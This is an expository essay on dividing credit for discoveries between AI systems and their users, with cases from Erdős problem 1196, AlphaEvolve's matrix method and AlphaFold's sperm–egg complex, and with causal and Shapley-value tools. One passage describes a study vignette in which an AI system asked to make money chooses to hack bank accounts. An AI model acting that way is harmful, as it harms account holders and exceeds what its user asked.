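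Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, list ten conditions for autonomous discovery rather than a scale. The agent must work in an open-ended mathematical language, produce proofs that others can verify, and be able to tell whether a theorem is new. It must propose theorems, prove them, and propose new definitions. It must select a few of these proposals as particularly interesting and give reasons for the choice. The selected proposals count as its discoveries, and independent tests should support its choices. The agent should also be able to produce a whole research programme, and it should keep finding new things as it adds its discoveries to what it knows.

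"New" here means new to the agent, so a system could meet the conditions by rediscovering long-known mathematics. The conditions are therefore more useful for judging what a system can do than for deciding who discovered something.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least *x*, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all members *a* can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The best bound before 2026 was about 1.399, due to Jared Lichtman of Stanford University.

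*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the new method with random chains of numbers. Each step divides the current number *n* by a randomly chosen prime power, until the chain reaches 1. Each power of a prime *p* that divides *n* is chosen with probability log *p*/log *n*. From 12, the chain goes to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each. Every number in the chain divides the one before it, so the chain can meet a primitive set at most once. Therefore, if a random chain passes through each *n* ≥ *x* with probability at least 1/(*M n* log *n*), the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over a primitive set of such numbers is at most *M*. A chain built from these steps gives an *M* of 1 plus a term of order 1/log *x*, which proves the conjecture. Earlier arguments had in effect always divided by the largest prime, which weakened their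 bounds by a constant factor.

Most of the contribution record is public. Price picked the problem on an idle Monday without knowing its history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. He used a single prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up. Barreto realised the proof was special, alerted experts, and had it translated into Lean with software from the company Math, Inc. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof, and people later added the language of random chains.

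None of these accounts gives the number of problems Price tried without success, though he told Scientific American that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes". Alexeev and colleagues mention several further proofs that Arb Research generated with GPT-5.4, which is some evidence that the success wasn't a fluke. That evidence would be weaker if the first proof was available to the model by then.

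Their paper also shows that a short disclosure can be precise. It credits autonomous runs of GPT-5.4 Pro with the first proofs of problem 1196 and of a related conjecture. For a third theorem, it lists the chain and two supporting lemmas as the main human contributions. The human authors produced and reviewed the final versions of all the proofs.

### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of their entries. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The reduction grows with the size of the matrices, because a large matrix can be cut into a 4×4 grid of blocks and the method applied again to each block multiplication. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds of this take about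 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

Google DeepMind's researchers chose the problem and wrote the scorer. AlphaEvolve also needs working code to start from, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists both the code and the evaluation metrics as user inputs. According to Google DeepMind (2025), two Gemini models then proposed changes to the code, a faster one for breadth and a stronger one for depth. Unlike Price's record, this one includes the total number of cases tested. AlphaEvolve matched the best known method on 38 of the 54 matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues tested, improved on it for 14 and did worse on two.

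Researchers then extended the result. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. By September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) included a version with 48 multiplications and 204 simpler operations, which works in any number system that allows division by 2. A record should therefore state which version of a method it covers.

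### Where the scales disagree

None of the three scales was designed with these two cases in mind, so the following grades are a matter of judgement.

| Scale | Problem 1196 | 48-multiplication method |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A2 | C2 |
| King | 1 | 3 |
| Caparelli Piochi | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, problem 1196 gets an A for autonomy because GPT-5.4 Pro produced the core of the proof, and posing a question doesn't count against an A. The matrix method gets a C because people supplied the starting code and the scorer. The scorer counts against an A because it does more than restate the question in a form a computer can use. To be helpful, it also has to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which is part of solving the problem.

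King's scale reverses the order. GPT-5.4 Pro is at Level 1 because it performed one bounded task that a person defined and whose result other people interpreted. AlphaEvolve proposed, tested and revised candidates for as long as it ran, within limits that people had set. That fits Level 3 if running a program counts as an experiment, but the rating is open to dispute because King gives "optimising a specified function" as an example of Level 1.

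In these cases, autonomy and intellectual contribution don't rise together, although Caparelli Piochi expects them to. The core finding on problem 1196 came from the AI system, as at Level 4, but humans chose the problem and validated the answer, as at Level 3. AlphaEvolve generated candidates as an assistant would, but no human chose among them at each step. It falls on the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, which Caparelli Piochi considers the most important because the system's intellectual input becomes substantial there.

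The scales give different grades mainly because they measure different things. Feng and colleagues ask where the main idea came from, which matters most for credit. King asks how much of the research process a system can run without people, so his grade is more useful to a safety official who wants to predict how the system would behave if left alone. But a Level 1 grade would be a poor reason for that official to ignore GPT-5.4 Pro, since it produced an idea that specialists had missed for decades. Neither system meets Barkeshli and colleagues' conditions, because people set both problems and neither system had to choose which of its findings mattered.

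### Grading each stage separately

The main objection to all these scales is that a single level can't describe work that people and the machine divide differently at each stage. Averaging the stages doesn't solve this. If people do everything at one stage and the machine does everything at the next, calling the result "collaboration" suggests that they worked together throughout, when they may never have done so.

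One reply is to grade each stage separately. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) partly does this by describing its five levels along four axes: who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks, who has the authority to validate results, and who bears scientific responsibility. The developers of a mathematics model reached a similar view in *ZGCM-1* (2026) after rating AI's autonomy in each task of their own development work. On his blog, What's new, Tao makes a related distinction between generating, verifying and digesting a proof (*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, 2026). AI tools made the first two very fast for problem 1196, but human experts still had to work slowly to digest the proof.

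Applying Feng and colleagues' letters to the five stages of a discovery gives a much clearer picture of both cases.

| Stage | Problem 1196 | 48-multiplication method |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | H | H |
| Having the key idea | A | C |
| Searching for the solution | A | A |
| Checking it | C | H, through a program people wrote |
| Recognising its significance | H | H |

Letter grades for each stage don't show how much that stage mattered, and people with a stake in the answer will disagree about that. Stages can also overlap. AlphaEvolve's scorer helped define the problem, guided the search and checked the results, so a careless judge could credit its writers three times. The record should list the scorer once and name the stages it served.

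If someone still needs a single grade, the most useful one is the grade for the stage that had been holding people up, provided the judge names that stage. For problem 1196 it was the key idea, since Tao thinks everyone who had worked on the problem made "a slight wrong turn at move one". That gives an A. For the matrix method it was arguably the search, which also gives an A, higher than AlphaEvolve's C for the work as a whole.

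## Tests for assigning a discovery to the AI system or its users

A contribution record shows who did what at each stage, but not how much each contribution mattered. A user may have written fifty prompts that changed nothing, or one hint without which the system would have failed. To tell these cases apart, a judge has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the contribution. There are several ways to do this, and they sometimes give different results.

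### Removing a contributor

In the removal test, the judge asks how likely the result would have been without the AI system, and how likely it would have been without the user. King includes this test in his rule for crediting AI. He would give a system substantive credit if it produced the essential new hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it.

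Erdős problem 1196 shows how the test works. Specialists had failed to prove the conjecture since 1966, so a proof that week was very unlikely without GPT-5.4 Pro. Without Liam Price, the model would not have worked on the problem that day. But he gave it no mathematical help, and many other people were giving Erdős problems to language models, so someone else would probably have tried this one before long. Price's absence would therefore have mattered much less over a year than over a day.

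The judge has to choose a deadline before applying the test. Without one, almost nobody gets credit, because people might eventually prove any theorem that has a proof. The judge also has to specify exactly what is missing in the imagined case. Price could have turned to another company's model if only GPT-5.4 Pro were missing, but would almost certainly have made no progress without any language model.

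Even with these details settled, the removal test credits too many things. It would credit electricity, for example, because the proof would not have appeared that day without it. King avoids this problem by also requiring an intellectual contribution, but a judge who uses removal alone needs a similar restriction.

### Replacing a contributor

In the replacement test, the judge considers whether any competent user would have done as well with the same system, and whether any comparable model would have done as well with the same user. Price's prompt contained no mathematics, so other users could probably have got the same proof. If Marcus is right about how much the Riemann proof depended on Levent Alpöge's guidance, Alpöge would be much harder to replace.

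Google DeepMind came close to running a replacement test on an AI system when it compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think. Both solved the same eight Erdős problems, so Aletheia's extra components were not essential for solving those.

Whether the AI system or its user made a discovery can depend on what the user already knew. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the value of an AI system's information on its own from the value it adds to what a particular person already knows. The same system may help a beginner a great deal and add almost nothing to an expert's judgement. A more capable system doesn't always help a given person more, because it may mostly supply information that person already has. Anyone who credits the system with a large contribution should therefore specify which user it helped.

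If the replacement test were used to award credit, it would deny credit to anyone who had capable rivals. Scheele and Priestley each prepared oxygen independently, so each could have replaced the other, but few historians would conclude that neither deserves credit. *Intuitive credit attribution and the priority rule*, which reports three experiments with participants in the UK, proposes that people give credit for an idea partly according to who had it first, a factor the replacement test does not include.

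The test is much more useful to a safety official, because if any competent user could have got the result, a great many people can probably get similar ones.

### When either contributor would have sufficed

Suppose a laboratory sets an AI system to work on a conjecture while one of its mathematicians works on it separately, and both finish a correct proof on the same evening. Removing either one would still leave the laboratory with the other's proof, so according to the removal test, neither made any difference.

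In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern measure a contributor's responsibility using the smallest number *N* of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. The degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), or zero if the contributor was not a cause.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six supporters is decisive, so *N* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the laboratory, only the existence of the other proof would have to change, so *N* is 1 and the system and the mathematician each have a degree of 1/2.

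Timing makes the calculation harder. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, but his degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if the judge may consider a case where Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if the judge rules that out because his aim is perfect. A system that finishes on Monday, when a mathematician would have finished on Friday, is in Suzy's position. A prize committee that rewards priority would probably choose 1, while someone measuring how much the system had added to mathematics by the weekend should prefer 1/2.

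Usually the judge doesn't know whether the mathematician would have finished. Chockler and Halpern allow for this uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities. If there was a 30% chance that the mathematician would have succeeded by Friday, then on the stricter reading, which gives Suzy 1/2, the system's expected degree of responsibility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 0.85.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment in which this model predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple removal rule did. The model is limited as a guide to credit because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions, which matter for moral responsibility. Its degrees of responsibility are also not shares of a whole, since six voters can each have a degree of 1, for a total of 6.

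### Dividing the result with the Shapley value

Someone who has to divide a sum of money or a percentage of the credit needs shares. The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematical study of cooperation, provides them. Let *v*(*S*) be the chance that a group *S* of contributors succeeds. The contributors join one at a time, and each gets whatever it adds to the chance of success at the moment it joins. Because this depends on who is already there, one averages over every possible order of joining. For *n* contributors, the share of contributor *i* is

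φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all groups *S* that don't include *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the Shapley value to measure how much a language model adds to a team of models, and gives the usual argument that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to what the whole group achieves. Interchangeable contributors get equal shares. A contributor that never changes the outcome gets nothing. If two tasks are combined into one, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the separate tasks.

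Suppose a user working alone has a 0.05 chance of solving a problem, the system with a generic prompt has a 0.40 chance, and the two together have a 0.60 chance. With neither, the chance is zero.

| Order of joining | User adds | System adds |
|---|---|---|
| User first, then system | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| System first, then user | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.475 |

The shares add up to 0.60, of which the user has about 21% and the system about 79%. With the same numbers, removing the system lowers the chance by 0.55 and removing the user lowers it by 0.20. These add up to 0.75, more than the 0.60 being divided, because working together adds 0.15 to the sum of the two separate chances and the removal test counts that 0.15 twice. The Shapley value gives each side half of the 0.15. This equal split follows from the four conditions, but no fact about the research shows that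 the user earned exactly half of that amount.

Users can also make results worse. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Losses were most common in decision-making, and combinations tended to gain when the human was initially the stronger partner. If the user in the example distracted the system, so that their joint chance was 0.35 instead of 0.60, the user would add 0.05 when joining first and subtract 0.05 when joining second, so the user's share would be zero.

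The Shapley value gives each party 1/2 both when neither could succeed alone but the two were certain to succeed together, and when either was certain to succeed alone. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility give each party 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the two approaches. It first counts a party as responsible if some group could guarantee the outcome with that party but not without it, and then divides the responsibility using the Shapley value.

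All these shares describe chances before the work began, not what happened in the attempt that succeeded. If the log shows that the system used none of the user's hints and found the proof another way, the user contributed nothing to the proof, even if their hints help on average. The contribution record should then take priority over the shares.

### Estimating the chances by rerunning the system

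Judges rarely know any of the three chances in the example, because a discovery happens only once and the user can't forget the answer afterwards. Newer models may have learned the answer in training, and the developer may have withdrawn the model that found it.

The chance that the system would make the discovery alone is the easiest to estimate, if the original version is still available. Someone other than the user writes several generic prompts that contain only the problem and an instruction to solve it. The system runs on them many times, without internet access and with the same amount of computing as in the original attempt. Experts then grade the answers without knowing which prompt produced which. Repeating this with the user's actual prompts estimates the chance for the system and user together, although it leaves out help that the user would have improvised in response to new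 output. The original success should not count in either estimate, because nobody would be testing this problem if that attempt had failed.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes an automated version for training teams of AI agents. It scores a run with and without a particular agent, and treats the difference as an approximation to that agent's Shapley value. This takes much less computation than trying every combination, but it is a removal test, so in the example above it would give 0.55 and 0.20 and count the joint gain twice.

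Even 50 reruns leave the system's true success rate uncertain. If it succeeds in 20 of them, the rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 54%. With the other two chances unchanged, its Shapley value would lie between about 0.41 and 0.54. If it fails in all 50, it might still solve the problem occasionally, since a system with a 6% success rate would fail every run in about one of every 22 sets of 50.

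The user's chance of succeeding alone is the hardest number to estimate. The best evidence is usually how often similar people have solved similar problems without AI in a similar amount of time. That rate is close to zero for a famous open problem but could be much higher for ordinary research. If the user in the example had a 0.30 chance alone instead of 0.05, the shares would be 0.25 for the user and 0.35 for the system, and the user's part of the total would double from 21% to 42%. A judge should give a range and say which chance was a guess.

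### The regress objection

These tests assume that the judge knows which contributors to list. The regress objection is that no list has a natural end.

1. Anyone or anything that was essential to a discovery deserves some credit for it.
2. The AI system was essential to this discovery, so it deserves some credit.
3. The system could contribute only because its developers built it and because other people wrote the texts from which it learned.
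4. The developers and the authors of the training data were therefore essential too.
5. So they also deserve credit, and by the same reasoning so do the people who taught them.

Credit ends up spread over so many people that naming a discoverer seems arbitrary. *Who wins the science prize when AI makes the discovery?*, a February 2026 article in The Hindu, accepts this conclusion and applies it to human science too. Antony Hewish won a Nobel Prize in 1974 for the discovery of pulsars, although his graduate student Jocelyn Bell Burnell had noticed the first one in the data. Theorists had predicted neutron stars in the 1930s, and other people built the telescope's receiver. The article calls the line between discoverers and everyone else a convention that tends to favour people who contribute near the end and people at wealthy institutions.

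The Shapley value can't stop the regress, and makes it easier to see. Suppose the judge in the earlier example lists the developer separately from the system. Neither is any use without the other, so they are interchangeable and get 0.25 each, and the user's share falls from 0.125 to 0.10. If the judge then adds the people who wrote the training data as a fourth party, each of the three parties other than the user gets about 0.17, and the user gets about 0.09. The system's share has fallen by almost two thirds only because the list is longer.

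Premise 1 is the weakest. If being essential were enough, Andrew Wiles's schoolteachers would share the credit for Fermat's Last Theorem. King's rule is narrower because it requires the contributor to have produced the particular hypothesis or proof. OpenAI's engineers built the model that solved problem 1196, but there is no sign that they knew how to solve it. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) similarly argues against crediting AI-generated art to the people who design and prompt the system, because none of them can accurately picture what it will produce.

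That argument is too broad if it rests on foresight alone, because a chemist who mixes two compounds to see what happens can't picture the result either, but may well discover something. A more convincing argument is that the developer's general work contributes equally to everything the system does, and so can't explain why the system solved one problem and failed on another. This doesn't apply to developers who also chose the problem and steered the agents, as OpenAI's researchers did with Navier–Stokes, because they contributed to that particular result as users.

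A narrower first premise still leaves some room for convention, but a convention can be reasonable if it fits the purpose of the person using it. Where to stop therefore depends on the question that person has to answer. A prize committee can stop at the people who made this result happen and thank earlier contributors in the citation. A journal can stop at someone who will answer for errors, and a patent office can stop at a human who conceived the invention. A safety official has no reason to separate the system from its developers or its training data, because people will use the finished system. These people can draw the line in different places without contradicting one another.

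Two recent papers support separating the questions. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes recognising historical influence from crediting those who worked on a finding together. It also proposes tracking where each idea came from and automatically paying contributors tiny royalties when a discovery earns money. That would put the regress to practical use, but someone would still have to decide how far back the payments go. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) finds that responsibility and credit are separated in practice, with "responsibility without ownership in peer review and ownership without credit in creative work". Even a perfect record of who did what would therefore not establish who should be held responsible.

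### How people assign credit in experiments

Judges and prize committees also have intuitions about AI, and several experiments suggest that these depend on more than what each party did.

The early work was about art. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait generated by a machine-learning program for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that selected and printed the image, and the publicity credited an artificial intelligence. Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose code Obvious appears to have lightly adapted, got nothing. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues gave online participants a short story based on the case and asked them to divide responsibility and money among those involved. Participants who rated the program above the median for humanlikeness gave it an average responsibility score of 4.75,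 compared with 3.03 from the others.

In a second study, Epstein and colleagues changed only the description of the AI. Some participants read about a tool that an artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted on its own. The second description led people to give more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist. Their division of the money among the humans shifted in the same way. The descriptions differed in what the AI was said to do and in how humanlike the language was, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. But a company that describes its system as an independent researcher may well be moving credit from the system's users to itself.

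Later experiments found that people also discount contributions because an AI made them. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 office and technical workers. Each imagined writing an academic, professional or technical text with either a colleague or an AI system, and rated how much authorship credit the partner deserved for different contributions. Participants consistently gave the AI less credit than the colleague for equivalent work.

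Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found the same pattern with blame. In their stories, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at about 80 and the user's at about 51. When an AI gave the instruction and a human decided to hack the accounts, the human's rating was over 92.

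Their study also included a form of the removal test, in which participants estimated how likely the harm would have been without each party. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, these estimates were about the same for the user and the AI, but participants still rated the user as more of a cause (82 versus 62). People evidently consider something besides removal when they judge who caused an outcome, and Carro and Lagnado think it is autonomy.

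Participants didn't follow the Shapley value either. When the story included the developer, their ratings of the user fell but their ratings of the AI barely changed, whereas in the calculation above the system lost the most. When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's causal rating fell from about 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions.

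Greater AI involvement can increase the total responsibility that people assign to the AI and the human. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, an experiment about legal decisions, randomly assigned participants to stories with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated human responsibility at 5.56, 4.44 and 3.87 respectively, and AI responsibility at 1.99, 3.22 and 4.76. The AI's rating rose by more than the human's fell.

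People may accept part of the regress objection when the training data belong to the user. *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 participants, repeated in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text if the model had been further trained on the user's earlier writing than if it was a standard model. They did not make this distinction when assigning blame for harmful texts.

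None of these AI experiments was about a scientific discovery, and blame may not work quite like credit. The experiments also describe how people judge, which may not be how they should. But the effects of wording are large enough to justify a simple check, in which a judge replaces the AI system with "a colleague" in the contribution record and sees whether the verdict changes. If it does, the judge should be able to give a reason, such as that the system, unlike a colleague, can't answer for errors.

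### Writing the verdict

For a verdict to be usable, the judge should state which stage of the discovery it covers, which party led that stage, what evidence supports this, and which decision-maker the verdict is for. The judge should also date it and note any important gap in the evidence.

The evidence should identify the system precisely, because a replacement test means little if nobody knows what was replaced. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends that papers give the model's name and version, the date of access, the standing instructions, and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. It also recommends that they state the kind of contribution AI made, such as suggesting a hypothesis or analysing data, and name the human responsible for verifying each contribution. That name is useful to a journal even when the human had no part in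 the idea.

For problem 1196, the same record supports these two verdicts.

| | Prize committee | Safety official |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Having the key idea | Having the key idea and searching for the proof |
| Party | GPT-5.4 Pro; no human supplied the idea | GPT-5.4 Pro, with almost any competent user |
| Evidence | The published prompt contains no mathematical hint, and specialists had missed the idea for decades | One prompt and about 80 minutes of work led to a proof |
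| Main gap | Whether the idea came from an uncited source in the training data | How many other problems Price tried without success |
| Date | December 2026 | December 2026 |

The prize committee may still decide to honour only humans, perhaps the mathematicians who turned the raw proof into one that others could use. If so, it should say which stage of the work it is honouring them for. The safety official can narrow the gap in the evidence by running the model on a fresh set of open problems and counting every failure.

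Sometimes the evidence won't support a verdict. If a company releases a proof without the prompts, and its staff had been working on the same problem for months, an outsider can't tell whether the system or the staff had the key idea. The entry for that stage should then read "undetermined" rather than "collaboration", which would be a guess, and should note which records would settle the question.

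## Protein structure: credit for AlphaFold and for the findings made with it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. People who say that AlphaFold made a discovery about proteins may mean the prediction method, the predicted shape of one protein, or a biological finding that somebody made with the help of a prediction. Credit for each should be judged separately because different parties did the decisive work.

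### The prediction method

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts where its atoms will be. It first gathers similar sequences from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on roughly 170,000 structures from past experiments uses these clues to build a three-dimensional model and estimate how reliable each part is.

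AlphaFold's reputation dates from CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet made public. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where a score of about 90 means a prediction is roughly as accurate as an experiment. Because the structures were unpublished, the program could not have copied them.

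Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper "for protein structure prediction", and the other half went to David Baker "for computational protein design", which means making proteins unlike any in nature. The official citation does not mention AlphaFold. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), credits Hassabis and Jumper with having "developed an AI model to solve a 50-year-old problem" and with predicting the structures of virtually all 200 million known proteins "with its help".

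That wording is fair for the method, because people had been trying to predict structures since the 1970s, and people designed the network and its training. Dividing the credit among those people is harder. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 has 34 authors, and a Nobel Prize can go to three people at most. The experimenters who produced the training structures got no share either, although AlphaFold could not have learned without them.

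### Individual structures

Two public databases treat the people behind a structure very differently.

| | Protein Data Bank | AlphaFold database |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of an entry | An experiment, such as scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein | A prediction from the amino acid sequence |
| Label for reliability | The experimental method and usually its resolution | A confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid |
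| Who gets credit | The scientists who deposited the structure, usually with a link to their paper | The organisations that made the prediction, and general papers about AlphaFold |

Scientific papers cite experimental and predicted structures differently. Elofsson, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse*, cite one experimental structure by its code, 5F4E, and by the 2016 paper of the team that solved it. For a predicted structure, they give the address of a file called AF-Q6P7N7-F1-model_v4, where Q6P7N7 is the protein's catalogue number and v4 is the version of the model. The file could be made without any scientist working on that protein in particular.

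Some proteins have both an experimental structure and a predicted one. Shortly after one team had worked out the shape of SPACA6, a protein on the surface of sperm, a prediction for it appeared in the AlphaFold database. According to *SPACA6 ectodomain structure reveals a conserved superfamily of gamete fusion-associated proteins*, the two versions of the part outside the cell differed by only 1.1 ångströms on average, about a ten-billionth of a metre. The experimenters deserve credit for establishing the structure, because nobody could have known that the prediction was so accurate without an experiment to compare it with. A strict removal test would give them little credit, since everyone would soon have had almost the same structure without them. AlphaFold's independent prediction is good evidence of what the system can do.

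Most predicted structures have never had such a check, and nobody has looked closely at many of them. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that the ESM Atlas, which the research organisation Biohub produced with a rival family of models, contains 1.1 billion predicted structures. It would be odd to count these as a billion discoveries. They show that a system can do one task a billion times, but a particular structure becomes a discovery only when someone finds out that it matters.

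### TMEM81 and the meeting of sperm and egg

Biologists had identified many of the proteins that sperm need for fertilisation, mostly by disabling genes, but they knew little about how these proteins fit together. In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, Deneke, Blaha and colleagues (2024) looked for missing partners with AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins bind to each other. Andrea Pauli's laboratory at the Research Institute of Molecular Pathology (IMP) in Vienna led the work.

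The scientists chose four sperm proteins that fish share with mammals: IZUMO1, SPACA6, DCST1 and DCST2. They paired each with about 1,400 other zebrafish testis proteins that either sit in a cell's membrane or leave the cell. AlphaFold-Multimer produced a model of each of the roughly 5,600 pairs, with a confidence score for the two proteins' relative positions.

IZUMO1 and SPACA6 were among the top-scoring pairs. The team had not expected this, because the human versions did not appear to bind to each other in a test tube. IZUMO1 also scored highly with TMEM81, a protein that nobody had linked to fertilisation. The scientists then ran all three proteins through the program together, and it predicted with high confidence that they form a complex in both fish and mice. When the scientists added Bouncer, a protein that zebrafish eggs need for fertilisation, the program placed it in a cleft between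 IZUMO1 and SPACA6.

All this was still a prediction, so the team tested it in several ways.

- **Disabling the gene.** Male fish and mice without TMEM81 were sterile, while females were fertile. Restoring the gene in the testis restored the males' fertility.
- **Measuring the other proteins.** In zebrafish sperm that lacked any one of the three, the other two fell to less than 10% of their normal level or disappeared.
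- **Pulling the complex out of sperm.** When the scientists attached a tag to TMEM81 and used it to extract the protein, IZUMO1 and SPACA6 came with it.
- **Changing the predicted contact points.** Experiments with altered amino acids at these points showed that male zebrafish need the complex to be fertile.
- **Testing the egg protein.** Bouncer stuck to human cells that made both IZUMO1 and SPACA6, but not to cells that made only one of them.

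The published paper, which made TMEM81 a showcase for AlphaFold, has 22 authors, all human. An earlier version, *A conserved fertilization complex of Izumo1, Spaca6, and Tmem81 mediates sperm-egg interaction* (2023), states that one of them, Alexander Schleiffer, "conducted phylogenetic analysis and discovered Tmem81". According to its methods section, a search for distant relatives of SPACA6 had independently found TMEM81 using PSI-BLAST, a sequence-comparison program from the 1990s.

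Journalists also differed in whether they credited the scientists or AlphaFold. ABC News' *Scientists show how sperm and egg come together* quoted Pauli saying "We discovered this mechanism", while another news story was headlined *AlphaFold reveals how sperm and egg hook up in intimate detail*.

Elofsson and colleagues identified TMEM81 separately. They searched a database of AlphaFold's predictions for proteins shaped like IZUMO1 and SPACA6, then tested all 120 possible pairings among 15 human proteins, including pairings of a protein with itself. Their predicted complex contained the same three sperm proteins and two egg proteins, JUNO and CD9. They also found that an anonymous Wikipedia contributor had suggested in 2020 that TMEM81 might be structurally related to IZUMO1.

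The removal test gives different results for different parts of the finding. Without AlphaFold, somebody would probably still have noticed TMEM81, since a sequence search had turned it up and a Wikipedia contributor had noticed it too. But guessing that it joins IZUMO1 and SPACA6 would have been much harder, because laboratory tests had suggested that those two don't bind. Without the Vienna team, Elofsson and colleagues would still have published the three-protein complex as a prediction, but someone else would have had to breed the fish and mice.

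A verdict for a prize committee, dated December 2026, could look like this.

| Stage | Leading party | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The Vienna scientists | They chose the four starting proteins and the candidates | None that matters |
| Having the key idea | AlphaFold-Multimer for the complex; a scientist and AlphaFold-Multimer separately for TMEM81 | The top-scoring pairs; the PSI-BLAST search | Which search found TMEM81 first |
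| Searching for the solution | AlphaFold-Multimer | About 5,600 predicted pairs | How often a high score means a real interaction |
| Checking it | The Vienna scientists and their collaborators | Experiments on fish, mice and human cells | Less evidence from living mammals than from fish that the three proteins bind |
| Recognising its significance | The Vienna scientists | They picked TMEM81 from the high scorers because it was conserved across vertebrates and related to the other two | Whether they would have picked it without the sequence search |

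Given this record, a committee could reasonably honour the biologists alone, provided it did not say that they had the idea for the complex unaided. A 2026 preprint, *The SPARK complex forms the molecular basis of vertebrate fertilization*, describes the three proteins as part of a larger complex that also includes DCST1, DCST2 and two newly identified proteins. Deciding who discovered the whole mechanism would require a new table.

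### Is AlphaFold an instrument?

IMP's *Beginning of life* (2024), the institute's announcement of the finding, calls AlphaFold a tool. On this view, its makers deserve credit for building it and its users for what they find with it, as with a microscope. The 2017 Nobel Prize in Chemistry fits this pattern. It went to three developers of cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen proteins, and nobody expected them to share the credit for every structure that others later obtained with it.

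The TMEM81 study gives the view some support. The scientists chose the question, and AlphaFold-Multimer would have produced a model for any two proteins they entered. As Elofsson and colleagues point out, the only specific information it had about the proteins was their sequences, so it used no knowledge of fertilisation.

The objection is that AlphaFold supplied the hypothesis, which a microscope doesn't do. The IMP announcement also supports this objection, since it quotes Victoria Deneke saying that AlphaFold "suggested promising candidates for further testing". A microscope image is also evidence that the thing in it exists, because light or electrons from the specimen produced it. AlphaFold-Multimer took no measurements of sperm, and its output was a proposal that could easily have been wrong.

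A complex predicted by AlphaFold is often wrong, or at least unproven. Elofsson and colleagues warn that the program may have put CD9 in their complex only because there was a hollow to fill and CD9 was one of the proteins available. A reviewer of *PPIscreenML is a method for structure-based screening of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold* complains that people treat a decent predicted complex as strong support for a real interaction. Comparing AlphaFold to a microscope encourages this mistake.

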